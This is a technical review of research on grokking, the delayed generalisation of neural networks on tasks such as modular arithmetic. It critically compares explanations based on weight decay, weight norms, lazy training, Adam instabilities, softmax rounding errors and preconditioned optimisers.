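| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (never fitted the training data) | – | – |

The last column is nearly constant, as the theories predict. Manir and Rupa conclude that both too little and too much weight decay prevent generalisation. The upper limit is clear, since doubling the best value stopped the network from fitting its training data. The lower limit may exist only because the runs were too short. At a decay of 0.00001, the pattern in the table implies a delay of about two million steps, five times as long as the runs.

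The results were less regular for transformers trained with AdamW. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 5, the mean delay went from 203,000 steps to 35,000, 44,000, 65,000 and then 24,000. Three runs per setting are too few for much confidence in that order. When Manir and Rupa repeated the last setting with five runs, the mean was 51,000 steps.

They also report that five networks of equal width, each run once, generalised at similar norms. They stress that a network with ReLU neurons took 6.9 times as long to generalise as one with smoother GELU neurons, yet did so at the same norm. The comparison is uneven because the GELU network had twice the weight decay. Compared with a GELU network that had equal decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long. The largest difference in norm among the five, 0.0254 against 0.0160, was between two transformers with different weight decay.

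### Generalising while the norm grows

Kumar and colleagues set out to show that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is necessary for grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23, using 90 per cent of the 529 entries in the addition table. They used plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked in both loss and accuracy while its weight norm increased. Other moduli between 13 and 31 gave the same result.

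This refutes any theory in which grokking requires weight decay or a fall in the total norm. It is a weaker objection to the efficiency explanation, which compares the norms of two circuits that produce the same outputs. A network may need a larger norm simply because it is still fitting its labels, and a purely memorising network might have needed an even larger one. But without weight decay, something else has to favour the efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete here, and suggest the implicit regularisation of gradient descent as a candidate. The best-known result on implicit regularisation, that the margin gradually grows, applies to losses such as cross-entropy, whereas Kumar and colleagues used squared error.

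Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression tasks cannot grok without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial regression appears to be an exception. The disagreement is partly about when a network counts as having fitted its data, because the small training error left in Kumar and colleagues' runs could still change the features.

The weight norm may be the wrong measure of complexity. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. One penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. Another penalised the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (its stretching factors in different directions), which favours matrices built from few patterns. On addition modulo 97, both penalties produced grokking, as weight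 decay did. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalised.

In their theorem, the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the penalty. The network first fits the training data close to its starting point, and the penalty then slowly selects among the solutions that fit. The theorem requires a small β and a loss that gradient descent can reduce to nearly zero near the starting point. It explains late generalisation only if the solutions the penalty favours also generalise. For instance, when the true answer had few nonzero entries, weight decay did not find it from any initial scale, but the penalty on absolute values did.

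In at least one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the final network has larger weights than the initial one but is much simpler by a different measure, the nuclear norm of the matrix of weight vectors. The example is their polynomial network with 100 inputs, an output scale of 1, ε = 0.25 and |β|² = 100 for the hidden direction β. From the random initial weights to the exact solution, the weight norm doubles, but the nuclear norm falls to a fifth of its initial value because the weights end up along one direction instead of 100.

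The calculation compares only the endpoints, and nothing in plain gradient descent penalises the nuclear norm directly. Notsawo and colleagues find that deeper linear networks can reach such solutions without an explicit penalty, but they do not identify a quantity that falls in the network trained on addition modulo 23. Until someone does, the claim that training reduces complexity is hard to test on that example, because there are many measures to choose from once the result is known.

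### Is the data more fundamental than the path?

The remaining part of the overfitting explanation concerns the data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) defines a low-loss region as all the weight settings whose loss on a given dataset is below a threshold. The network's architecture and the data alone determine this region, while the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay affect the path that training takes. On this account, grokking requires that the regions for the training and test sets overlap only in part, and that the network enters the training region well before it reaches the overlap.

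Tian and colleagues call the imperfect overlap the root cause of grokking. It is necessary almost by definition, because if every setting with low training loss also had low test loss, the two losses would become low together. But it does not explain why the network takes so long to reach the overlap.

Their experiment is more informative than the definition. They trained the usual transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, but always placed a + b and b + a in the same half. They kept the training set size, network and training settings the same. Across ten seeds and different such splits, the network fitted its training data but test accuracy stayed low. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together towards 70 per cent, compared with about half in a random split.

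The effect makes sense if one counts distinct facts instead of entries. The table contains 4,753 sums if order is ignored. A random half of the table includes about 3,540 of them in at least one order, while the symmetric half includes about 2,380. For a network that can exploit the fact that order doesn't matter, the symmetric split therefore resembles a training set one third smaller. This refines Varma and colleagues' idea of a critical dataset size more than it contradicts it. Since the delay grows steeply as data become scarce, some of these networks might still have generalised in a much longer run.

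### Where weight decay and lazy training meet

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues fits both explanations, because in it weight decay causes a transition from lazy to rich training. Decay shrinks the factor that multiplies the output until the network can no longer fit its data with fixed features. Kumar and colleagues interpret weight decay similarly, citing a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that it changes the NTK at a rate proportional to its strength. This would make the delay inversely proportional to the decay, a trend that is therefore consistent with both an account based on norms and one based on features.

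The two accounts do make different predictions when training is made more or less lazy without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues returned to the student and teacher networks of Liu and colleagues, kept the student's doubled initial weights, and varied its output scale. A smaller output scale removed the delay, and a larger one lengthened it, as their account predicts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could cancel the effect of weight decay in a transformer trained on modular addition. With an output scale of 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the model took a long time to generalise after fitting the training data. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed this delay, but raising the output scale to 1.4 with the decay still at 5 brought it back. They conclude that weight decay speeds up feature learning and a larger output scale slows it down.

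The conclusion is plausible, but the problem that Singh and colleagues found in the transformer sweep may affect this test too. If Kumar and colleagues again divided the learning rate by the square of the output scale, the amount of decay in each step was as follows, in multiples of the base learning rate:

| Output scale | Weight decay | Delay | Decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | long | 4 |
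| 0.5 | 5 | none | 20 |
| 1.4 | 5 | long | 2.6 |

The two runs with little decay per step had a long delay, and the run with a lot had none. On that assumption, weight decay alone could explain all three results. The student and teacher experiment also used an adaptive optimiser, so it may have the same flaw. Repeating both tests with the learning rate and the decay per step held fixed would show whether the output scale has an effect of its own.

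## Do adaptive optimisers or rounding errors cause the delay?

In Power and colleagues' division run, the network generalised without weight decay, so something else must have moved it away from the solution it first found. The run used Adam and, like nearly all training, limited-precision arithmetic. Either could matter late in training, when the loss and its gradient are tiny.

### How Adam changes the size of a step

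Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so its steps shrink in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. Here ε is a small number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, the step is close to η in size, however small the gradient is, until the gradient becomes comparable to ε. With a learning rate of 0.001, the step sizes are:

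| Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00099 | 0.00009 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient keeps shrinking after the network has fitted its training data. Plain gradient descent then almost stops, while Adam still takes large steps.

### The slingshot mechanism

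Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment with Adam and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, and validation accuracy began to rise after step 100,000. In between, training alternated between stable and unstable periods. The norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low and the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, its features changed quickly and the norm levelled off. Later, the norm began to grow again. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot.

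Validation accuracy typically rose when the norm stopped growing. Slingshots also appeared in image classifiers and deep linear networks, with Adam, AdamW and a related adaptive optimiser, RMSProp. They did not appear with gradient descent, even when it used momentum (a running average of past gradients).

Thilak and colleagues suggest that the norm grows until the loss surface curves too sharply for Adam's large steps, which then move the weights to a different region. They illustrate this with a quadratic loss and a simplified version of Adam, which is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With a learning rate η of 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. A larger ε should therefore prevent slingshots.

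As ε increased, slingshots became rarer and generalisation came later. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Across many arithmetic tasks without weight decay, every network that grokked also had slingshots, but some networks had slingshots without grokking.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ε also changes the size of ordinary steps. As the table shows, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes the step for a gradient of 10⁻⁸ about 500 times smaller. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights had nearly stopped changing, whether or not the instabilities were useful. The same doubt applies to a comparison in which the network did not generalise after 1.5 million steps of gradient descent with momentum.

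Other experiments separate the two effects better. Thilak and colleagues rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length, and with a suitable setting the network still grokked on division without the instability. Weight decay also led to good generalisation without clear slingshots, and did so much sooner. They conclude that limiting the growth of the weights may matter most and that slingshots are an inefficient way to do it. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that limiting the size of the gradient to reduce the spikes slowed generalisation but did not prevent it.

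### Grokking with plain gradient descent

Grokking does not require an adaptive optimiser. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used full-batch gradient descent to train a two-layer network on 49 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with squared error and no weight decay or other regularisation. The test loss peaked just before the network began to generalise.

Gromov's paper appeared in January 2023, nine months before Kumar and colleagues described their own runs with plain gradient descent, including the one on addition modulo 23. Gromov cites 2022 work by Barak and colleagues, who observed grokking on a parity task with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step.

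These results show that adaptive optimisers are unnecessary in some settings, but they can still affect training. In Gromov's experiments, adaptive optimisers and regularisation made the network generalise in fewer epochs and from a smaller share of the table, and momentum seemed to account for much of the improvement. Gromov could not rule out that gradient descent would also have generalised from about 20 per cent of the table if run for an extremely long time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that learning with adaptive optimisers is less well understood.

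Both counterexamples also used shallow networks and squared error, whereas the slingshot runs used cross-entropy. Squared error increases when an output overshoots its target, but cross-entropy keeps pushing the outputs to grow until they exceed the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

### How rounding stops training

The probabilities in cross-entropy come from the softmax function, which gives answer k the probability

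$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the network's output for that answer. The gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k-1$ for the right answer and $p_k$ for a wrong one.

Single precision, the standard format, stores about seven significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.00000012. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's output is larger by 20. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest output first, so the sum is 1 + e⁻²⁰, or about 1.000000002, which the computer rounds to 1. The right answer then has a probability of exactly 1, a loss of exactly 0 and no gradient. The wrong answer still has a gradient, because single precision can store very small numbers as long as they are not added to large ones.

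| Lead of the right answer | Its exact gradient | Its gradient in single precision | Wrong answer's gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | −3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | −2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. With two possible answers, it begins when the lead reaches about 17 in single precision, or about 37 in double precision, which stores about 16 digits.

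They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the training examples affected by softmax collapse. When they trained on 40 per cent of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. With larger shares, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse set in. Computing the softmax in double precision delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while half precision brought the collapse on sooner and stopped test accuracy at a lower level. In another run, they removed the gradients for the correct answers while a network was generalising, and this also stopped its progress.

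Rounding therefore explains why some networks never generalise without weight decay, but it does not by itself explain why others generalise late. Prieto and colleagues give a different reason for the delay.

### Growing without changing the answers

A network that already gives the right answers can reduce its loss further by scaling up its outputs. For example, if its outputs for two answers are 5 and 0, and the first answer is right, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling both outputs reduces it to 0.000045. In a homogeneous network, the outputs can grow in this way if all the weights grow in proportion. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. They found that once training accuracy was perfect, the updates pointed increasingly along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They argue that this growth delays generalisation by dominating the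 updates, and eventually causes softmax collapse.

They propose a remedy for each problem. To avoid the collapse, they replace the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

$$s(z) = \begin{cases} z+1 & \text{if } z\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-z} & \text{if } z<0 \end{cases}$$

For outputs of 20 and 0, this gives the right answer a probability of 21/22, or about 95 per cent, so its gradient is far too large to disappear in rounding. To prevent the growth itself, they remove the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

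$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

On addition modulo 113, the results were as follows:

| Method | Weight decay | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, single precision | none | no improvement |
| Ordinary softmax, double precision | none | no improvement with 40% of the table |
| Stable softmax | none | rises late |
| Ordinary softmax, projected gradient | none | rises almost together with training accuracy |
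| Ordinary softmax | moderate | rises late, but sooner with stronger decay |

The projected gradient led to generalisation sooner than the best strength of weight decay that Prieto and colleagues tried. A transformer trained on subtraction with the projected gradient reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps. The researchers explain the delay under weight decay by saying that enlarging the weights at first reduces the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty. The remaining updates have to change the network's answers only when this stops being true.

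Neither remedy isolates the effect of rounding. The stable softmax changes the loss function, and its gradient would shrink more slowly even on a computer with perfect precision. Double precision tests rounding more directly, but with 40 per cent of the table it was not enough, perhaps because it only postpones the collapse. The projected gradient keeps the weight norm almost constant when the steps are small. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already nearly removed the delay on modular addition by holding the norm at a small value, so the projected-gradient result is also consistent with an explanation based on the norm.

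Prieto and colleagues weakened the case for lazy training as a general cause. Changing the output scale altered the delay in a shallow network trained with squared error, as Kumar and colleagues had found. But in deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, no output scale they tried produced grokking without regularisation. Rounding in the softmax could explain the failures with cross-entropy, but not those of the deeper networks trained with squared error, because squared error involves no softmax.

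The delay also depends on how easily a network can memorise the inputs. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number as a random list of 14 binary digits instead of giving each number its own input, training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation.

### Rounding as the source of slingshots

Rounding also seems to cause the spikes that Thilak and colleagues attributed to curvature. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated most of Thilak's experiments. The spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in double precision, even though the weights were still in single precision.

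The explanation starts from the last row of the rounding table. The gradients for the possible answers should add up to zero, but after softmax collapse only the positive ones remain. Each step then pushes the average of the last layer's weight vectors away from the average feature vector, and pushes the features the opposite way. Liu, Cao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two averages reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually the correct answer's lead shrinks enough on some examples for the missing gradient to return.

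Adam takes much larger steps when the gradient returns, because its running average of squared gradients has become tiny. With β₂ = 0.95, the average gradient before a spike was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the returning gradient is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's formula then gives a step of about 0.0004, which matches the measured steps. Steps just before the spike were typically about 0.00001. Moving so many weights 40 times as far as before is enough to make the network's predictions almost random.

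As a further check, Liu, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average from the gradients so that the gradients summed to zero again, and the spikes disappeared. They also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the loss was exactly zero, with a learning rate of 100,000. A spike occurred at about the same time, but the network never recovered from it. The instability therefore requires steps that are very large relative to the gradient, and these usually come from Adam. The peaks in curvature that Thilak and colleagues measured could be a result of the spikes rather than their cause.

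In the division run by Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots help because they move the network out of full softmax collapse. If so, rounding errors both stall learning and trigger the spikes that restart it. This could explain why slingshots and grokking occur together without weight decay, but not why the network had failed to generalise before the collapse.

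### Step size relative to weight size

A step of fixed length turns a long weight vector through a smaller angle than a short one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore define an effective learning rate:

$$\frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{ for Adam}$$

For gradient descent, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the square of the weight norm. This is because, in a network whose outputs do not depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling the weights halves the gradient as well as the relative change from a step of a given size. For other networks the definition is only approximate. On this view, growing weights slow the learning of features, and weight decay helps by keeping the effective rate from falling.

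Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 117. When they let the weight norm change freely, the network needed strong weight decay to generalise consistently. When they rescaled the weights periodically to keep the norm roughly constant, the network generalised quickly across random seeds, so the norm did not have to fall below its initial value.

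The result did not carry over to a transformer with layer normalisation, which failed to generalise at all when its norm was held constant. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to large inputs to the attention layer, which make it hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters restored generalisation, so a high effective learning rate is not sufficient.

In their most direct test, they changed the learning rate during a run while holding the norm constant. They first trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking. When they then raised it to 0.01, the internal features changed quickly and the networks generalised. Neither happened when they raised it to 0.001. This is good evidence that, at least in this transformer, the delay can depend on when the steps become large enough. It also fits Kumar and colleagues' claim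 that late feature learning ends the delay.

The effective learning rate cannot explain all of the weight norm's effect, though. When Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm 15 per cent above its usual value, the time to generalise roughly tripled. The larger norm lowers the effective rate by only 13 per cent for Adam and 24 per cent for gradient descent. If the time were inversely proportional to the effective rate, it would have risen by at most a third.

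### Does a newer optimiser shorten the wait?

Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running sum of past gradients and writes it as $U\Sigma V^T$, where Σ contains the singular values. It then replaces this sum with approximately $UV^T$, which sets every singular value to about 1, so directions with weak gradients receive steps as large as those with strong gradients. These directions belong to individual weight matrices and are not the modes of the NTK. Researchers still train the embeddings and the output layer with AdamW.

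Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) found in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* that networks reached 95 per cent validation accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. They pooled the results over several tasks and three versions of the softmax, so the averages are weak evidence of how the optimisers compare in any one setting.

In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) separated Muon's components on addition modulo 97. The table shows the mean number of steps over five runs at a learning rate of 0.001.

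| Optimiser | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon without its additional scaling factor | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon without equal singular values | 3,088 | 4,932 |

Equalising the singular values thus accounts for the improvement, but Muon is not always faster. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first reached the threshold slightly sooner than Muon. On subtraction, AdamW took 5,850 steps and Muon 8,925, and one of the five Muon runs never reached the threshold. Wang attributes the slow result to the scaling factor, but Muon still took 6,230 steps without it. These figures also measure the time to generalise, not the delay after fitting the training data, and a faster optimiser may fit that data sooner too.

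Models can fall back below the threshold after reaching it. In Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, the median time to generalise on addition modulo 113 was 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. All nine Muon settings in the sweep later lost test accuracy, as did four of the seven AdamW settings that had generalised.

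Rounding errors caused at least some of these collapses. Janati and colleagues took five Muon networks that had already generalised and continued training them with a more accurate calculation of cross-entropy. None had another collapse on both training and test data by step 100,000. When the researchers instead kept the ordinary calculation and cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five collapsed.

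Four networks were trained with the accurate calculation from the start, using a version of the transformer that normalises its internal signals. They still collapsed, this time because of updates to the embeddings, but all four grokked first. Rounding in the cross-entropy is therefore not necessary for grokking, even when cross-entropy is the loss.

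## Does the delay vanish when all components are learned at the same rate?

Muon takes equally large steps along every direction of a weight matrix, but those directions are not the modes of the NTK. Jiang and colleagues equalise the rates at which the NTK modes are learned, which makes their work the most direct test of whether uneven learning rates cause grokking. If a slow mode delays generalisation, speeding it up should shorten the delay.

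### How curvature evens out the rates

Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta J^T(f-y)$. The Levenberg-Marquardt method, a form of preconditioned gradient descent, first multiplies this step by the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(J^TJ+\mu I)^{-1}J^T(f-y)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and μ is a positive number called the damping, which stops the inverse from blowing up when $J^TJ$ has eigenvalues near zero. With infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

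$$\frac{df}{dt} = -J(J^TJ+\mu I)^{-1}J^T(f-y) = -K(K+\mu I)^{-1}(f-y)$$

The matrix $K(K+\mu I)^{-1}$ has the same eigenvectors as $K$, so the modes are the same as before. Only their rates change:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu+\lambda_i}\,e_i$$

A mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks at a rate close to 1 when λ is far above μ, and at a rate of about λ/μ when λ is far below μ. The slowest modes can therefore still shrink at very different rates.

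The Gauss-Newton method leaves out the damping and ignores all eigenvalues below a cutoff. Modes above the cutoff shrink at a rate of exactly 1, and modes below it never shrink. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the rates are:

| Method | Fast mode | Slow mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Levenberg-Marquardt, μ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 50 |
| Levenberg-Marquardt, μ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 10 |
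| Levenberg-Marquardt, μ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gauss-Newton, cutoff below 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauss-Newton, cutoff above 0.01 | 1 | 0 | – |

When μ equals the smallest eigenvalue, the ratio is always below 2. In the earlier two-mode example, the test loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value at time 230, and a damping of 0.01 would cut this to 4.6. A cutoff above 0.01 would freeze the slow mode, so the test loss would never fall.

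These formulas assume that $K$ is constant. Jiang and colleagues say their theory is mainly meaningful in the lazy regime and that convergence in the rich regime is largely an open question.

### A linear model would lose its delay too

In the linear teacher-student model of Levi and colleagues, the test loss falls late because the student learns some directions slowly. With more examples than dimensions, Gauss-Newton would shrink every component of the difference between the student's and teacher's weights at the same rate. The training and test losses would then fall together, even though the model cannot learn features. A shorter delay under preconditioning is therefore good evidence that slowly learned directions caused the delay, but it does not show that the network moved from lazy to rich training.

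Preconditioning also leaves the final result of lazy training unchanged. Suppose a lazy network trains until its error on every training example is zero. Under gradient descent, its output on a new input x changes in total by

$$k(x)^T K^{-1}\,(y-f_0)$$

where $k(x)$ lists the values of $K(x,x_i)$ for the training examples and $f_0$ lists the network's initial outputs on them. Integrating the Levenberg-Marquardt equation gives the same expression, because the factor $(K+\mu I)^{-1}$ in each step cancels against the changed rates. A lazy network thus reaches the same function sooner. If that function generalises badly, preconditioning cannot help until the features change.

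### Errors at each frequency

Jiang and colleagues first checked the predicted rates on a regression problem with one input. The target was a sum of three sine waves, sampled at 100 evenly spaced points, and the network had two layers with 80 hidden neurons. They compared gradient descent, Levenberg-Marquardt with damping of 0.5 or 0.1, and Gauss-Newton, tracking the error in the first ten Fourier frequencies.

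Gradient descent reduced the low-frequency errors first. Under Gauss-Newton, all ten errors fell exponentially at nearly the same rate, and Levenberg-Marquardt approached this uniform rate as the damping decreased. The advantage ended when the network left the lazy regime. Gauss-Newton also gave uniform rates on a function of two inputs with sudden jumps, where high frequencies matter more.

In another test, a network learned low-, medium- and high-frequency solutions to Poisson's equation. Levenberg-Marquardt reduced the loss at a similar rate for all three, and its advantage over Adam grew with frequency.

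These experiments support the formulas for lazy training, but they measure how well a network fits its target and do not involve a delay between training and test performance.

### Two tasks on which the delay shrank

For their first grokking experiment, Jiang and colleagues used addition modulo 23, with the same network size as Kumar and colleagues and the same share of the addition table for training. They tested output scales of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. With gradient descent, the delay grew as the output scale increased. With Levenberg-Marquardt, the delay was much shorter, and the test curves were similar at all four scales.

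The second experiment repeated the polynomial regression of Kumar and colleagues, with 100 inputs, 500 neurons, 450 training examples and ε = 0.25. A larger output scale α again lengthened the delay between fitting and generalising under gradient descent, but under Levenberg-Marquardt the delay did not depend on α.

That independence from scale is weaker evidence than it appears, because Jiang and colleagues chose the damping separately for each scale. Multiplying a network's output by s multiplies the eigenvalues of $K$ by s², so the rate of a mode becomes

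$$\frac{s^2\lambda}{\mu+s^2\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{\mu/s^2+\lambda}$$

Thus μ/s² controls how even the rates are. For the addition task, it varies greatly if the damping values are taken in the order Jiang and colleagues list them. The last column gives the ratio of rates for two modes whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 at an output scale of 1.

| Output scale s | Damping μ | μ/s² | Ratio of rates |
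|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.0022 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 1.06 |

The laziest network therefore learned at almost perfectly even rates, while the least lazy one's rates were still quite uneven. (In the paper's main text, the output is multiplied by the *square* of the scale, which would make the contrast greater.) In the polynomial task the damping was 0.1/α, so doubling α made the effective damping eight times smaller. The delays may have looked alike because the rates were equalised more strongly at large scales. A fairer comparison would increase μ in proportion to s².

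Jiang and colleagues also measured the polynomial network's error at the highest Fourier frequency along two lines through the input space. One line passed through a training input and the other through the point whose coordinates are all 1. Gradient descent removed the error along the first line quickly, but the time it took along the second depended on α. Levenberg-Marquardt removed the error along both lines at about the same time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to spectral bias. However, the target is a parabola along every line through the origin, so the two lines differ in direction, not frequency. Slow modes of the NTK could explain why the error along the second line falls later, but a bias towards low frequencies in the input could not.

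### Did the features change in these runs?

A lazy network could hardly have learned either task. In the polynomial task, 450 examples are far too few for a network to determine all the coefficients of a general quadratic function of 100 inputs without changing its features.

On the addition table, a very wide lazy network should do worse than guessing. Its initial kernel depends only on whether two examples share their first number, their second number, both or neither, so its prediction for a held-out pair is the sum of a term for the pair's row and a term for its column. Each answer appears once in each row and column. If the held-out entry's answer is 7, no training entry in its row or column has that answer, but most other answers do appear there. The network would therefore tend to give 7 the lowest score.

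So when the preconditioned networks generalised on these tasks, their features had probably changed as well. This fits Jiang and colleagues' claim that preconditioning brings a network to the rich regime sooner, and the equations suggest how. A lazy network must move its weights much further to remove an error in a slow mode than in a fast one, and preconditioning does not change that distance. For a mode with eigenvalue 0.01, gradient descent takes about 460 units of time to cover 99 per cent of the distance, while Levenberg-Marquardt with a damping of 0.01 takes about 9. With preconditioning, the large movements that can break the linear approximation therefore come much earlier.

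If this is right, preconditioning changes both how evenly the components are learned and when features change, so we can't tell from using it which matters more. Jiang and colleagues do not report how the kernel changed during these runs. Measuring the kernel when the test loss fell would help separate the two effects, as would repeating the experiment with a network whose features cannot change.

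### Where equal rates were not enough

Levenberg-Marquardt again shortened the delay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights enlarged to make the network grok, but its final test accuracy was lower than AdamW's. Its loss was also lower, and kept falling while accuracy barely improved.

Jiang and colleagues then used Levenberg-Marquardt for 2,000 steps and AdamW for the next 20,000. Test accuracy rose to at least the level AdamW had reached alone, and runs with five more random seeds gave similar curves. They infer that the preconditioned phase fits everything that can be learned in the lazy regime and that AdamW then learns the features. But the switch also introduced a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate ten times as high. Either could have improved accuracy, so a run with the same switch but no weight decay would be useful.

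Their transformer experiment is the least favourable to their explanation. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Validation accuracy rose earlier with preconditioning than with Adam, but it stalled at about 45 per cent, whereas Adam reached nearly 100 per cent. More preconditioned steps did not raise the accuracy, and the validation loss stayed flat or rose slightly.

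Switching optimisers helped on the images but not in this run. When Jiang and colleagues changed to Adam after 3,000 steps, the network took about as long to generalise fully as one trained with Adam from the start, and its validation loss rose sharply before it did. If a slow passage through the lazy regime were the main cause of the delay, the network with the head start should have generalised sooner. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the preconditioned solution lies far from one that generalises.

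This is not clearly a refutation, because Adam may have destroyed the network's earlier progress. The rise in validation loss is consistent with this, and Adam's steps can be large even when gradients are tiny.

The other reason is that the method probably stopped equalising the modes once the network had fitted its training data. With cross-entropy, the curvature matrix becomes $J^THJ+\mu I$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which shrink as the network becomes confident. With two possible answers and the right one's logit ahead by 10, the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is about 0.00009. The damping in this run never fell below 0.1, so only modes with an NTK eigenvalue above roughly 1,100 would have curvature above the damping. For the rest, the method would act like gradient descent with a larger learning rate, and the gradient would be close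 to zero. The run therefore tests equal rates while the network is fitting its data, but tests them poorly during the delay.

### Can preconditioning keep a network lazy?

The main outside evidence on why preconditioned networks stall comes from Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024), in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*. They designed networks whose layers can all be run backwards, which let them compute exact Gauss-Newton steps for models with up to 147 million weights.

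With a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss-Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam or gradient descent. On full datasets of digits and small photographs, processed in batches of 1,024, it made good progress at first, but then both training and test loss levelled off. Each step greatly reduced the loss on its own batch but helped less on other batches. A smaller learning rate, weight decay and the usual ways of regularising the inverse did not fix this.

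The NTK and the internal representations hardly changed under Gauss-Newton but changed substantially under Adam. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for their view that preconditioned networks stay near the lazy regime. This result also weakens the argument from distance, because the weights did move under Gauss-Newton. In networks this wide, the weights can change a lot without producing new features.

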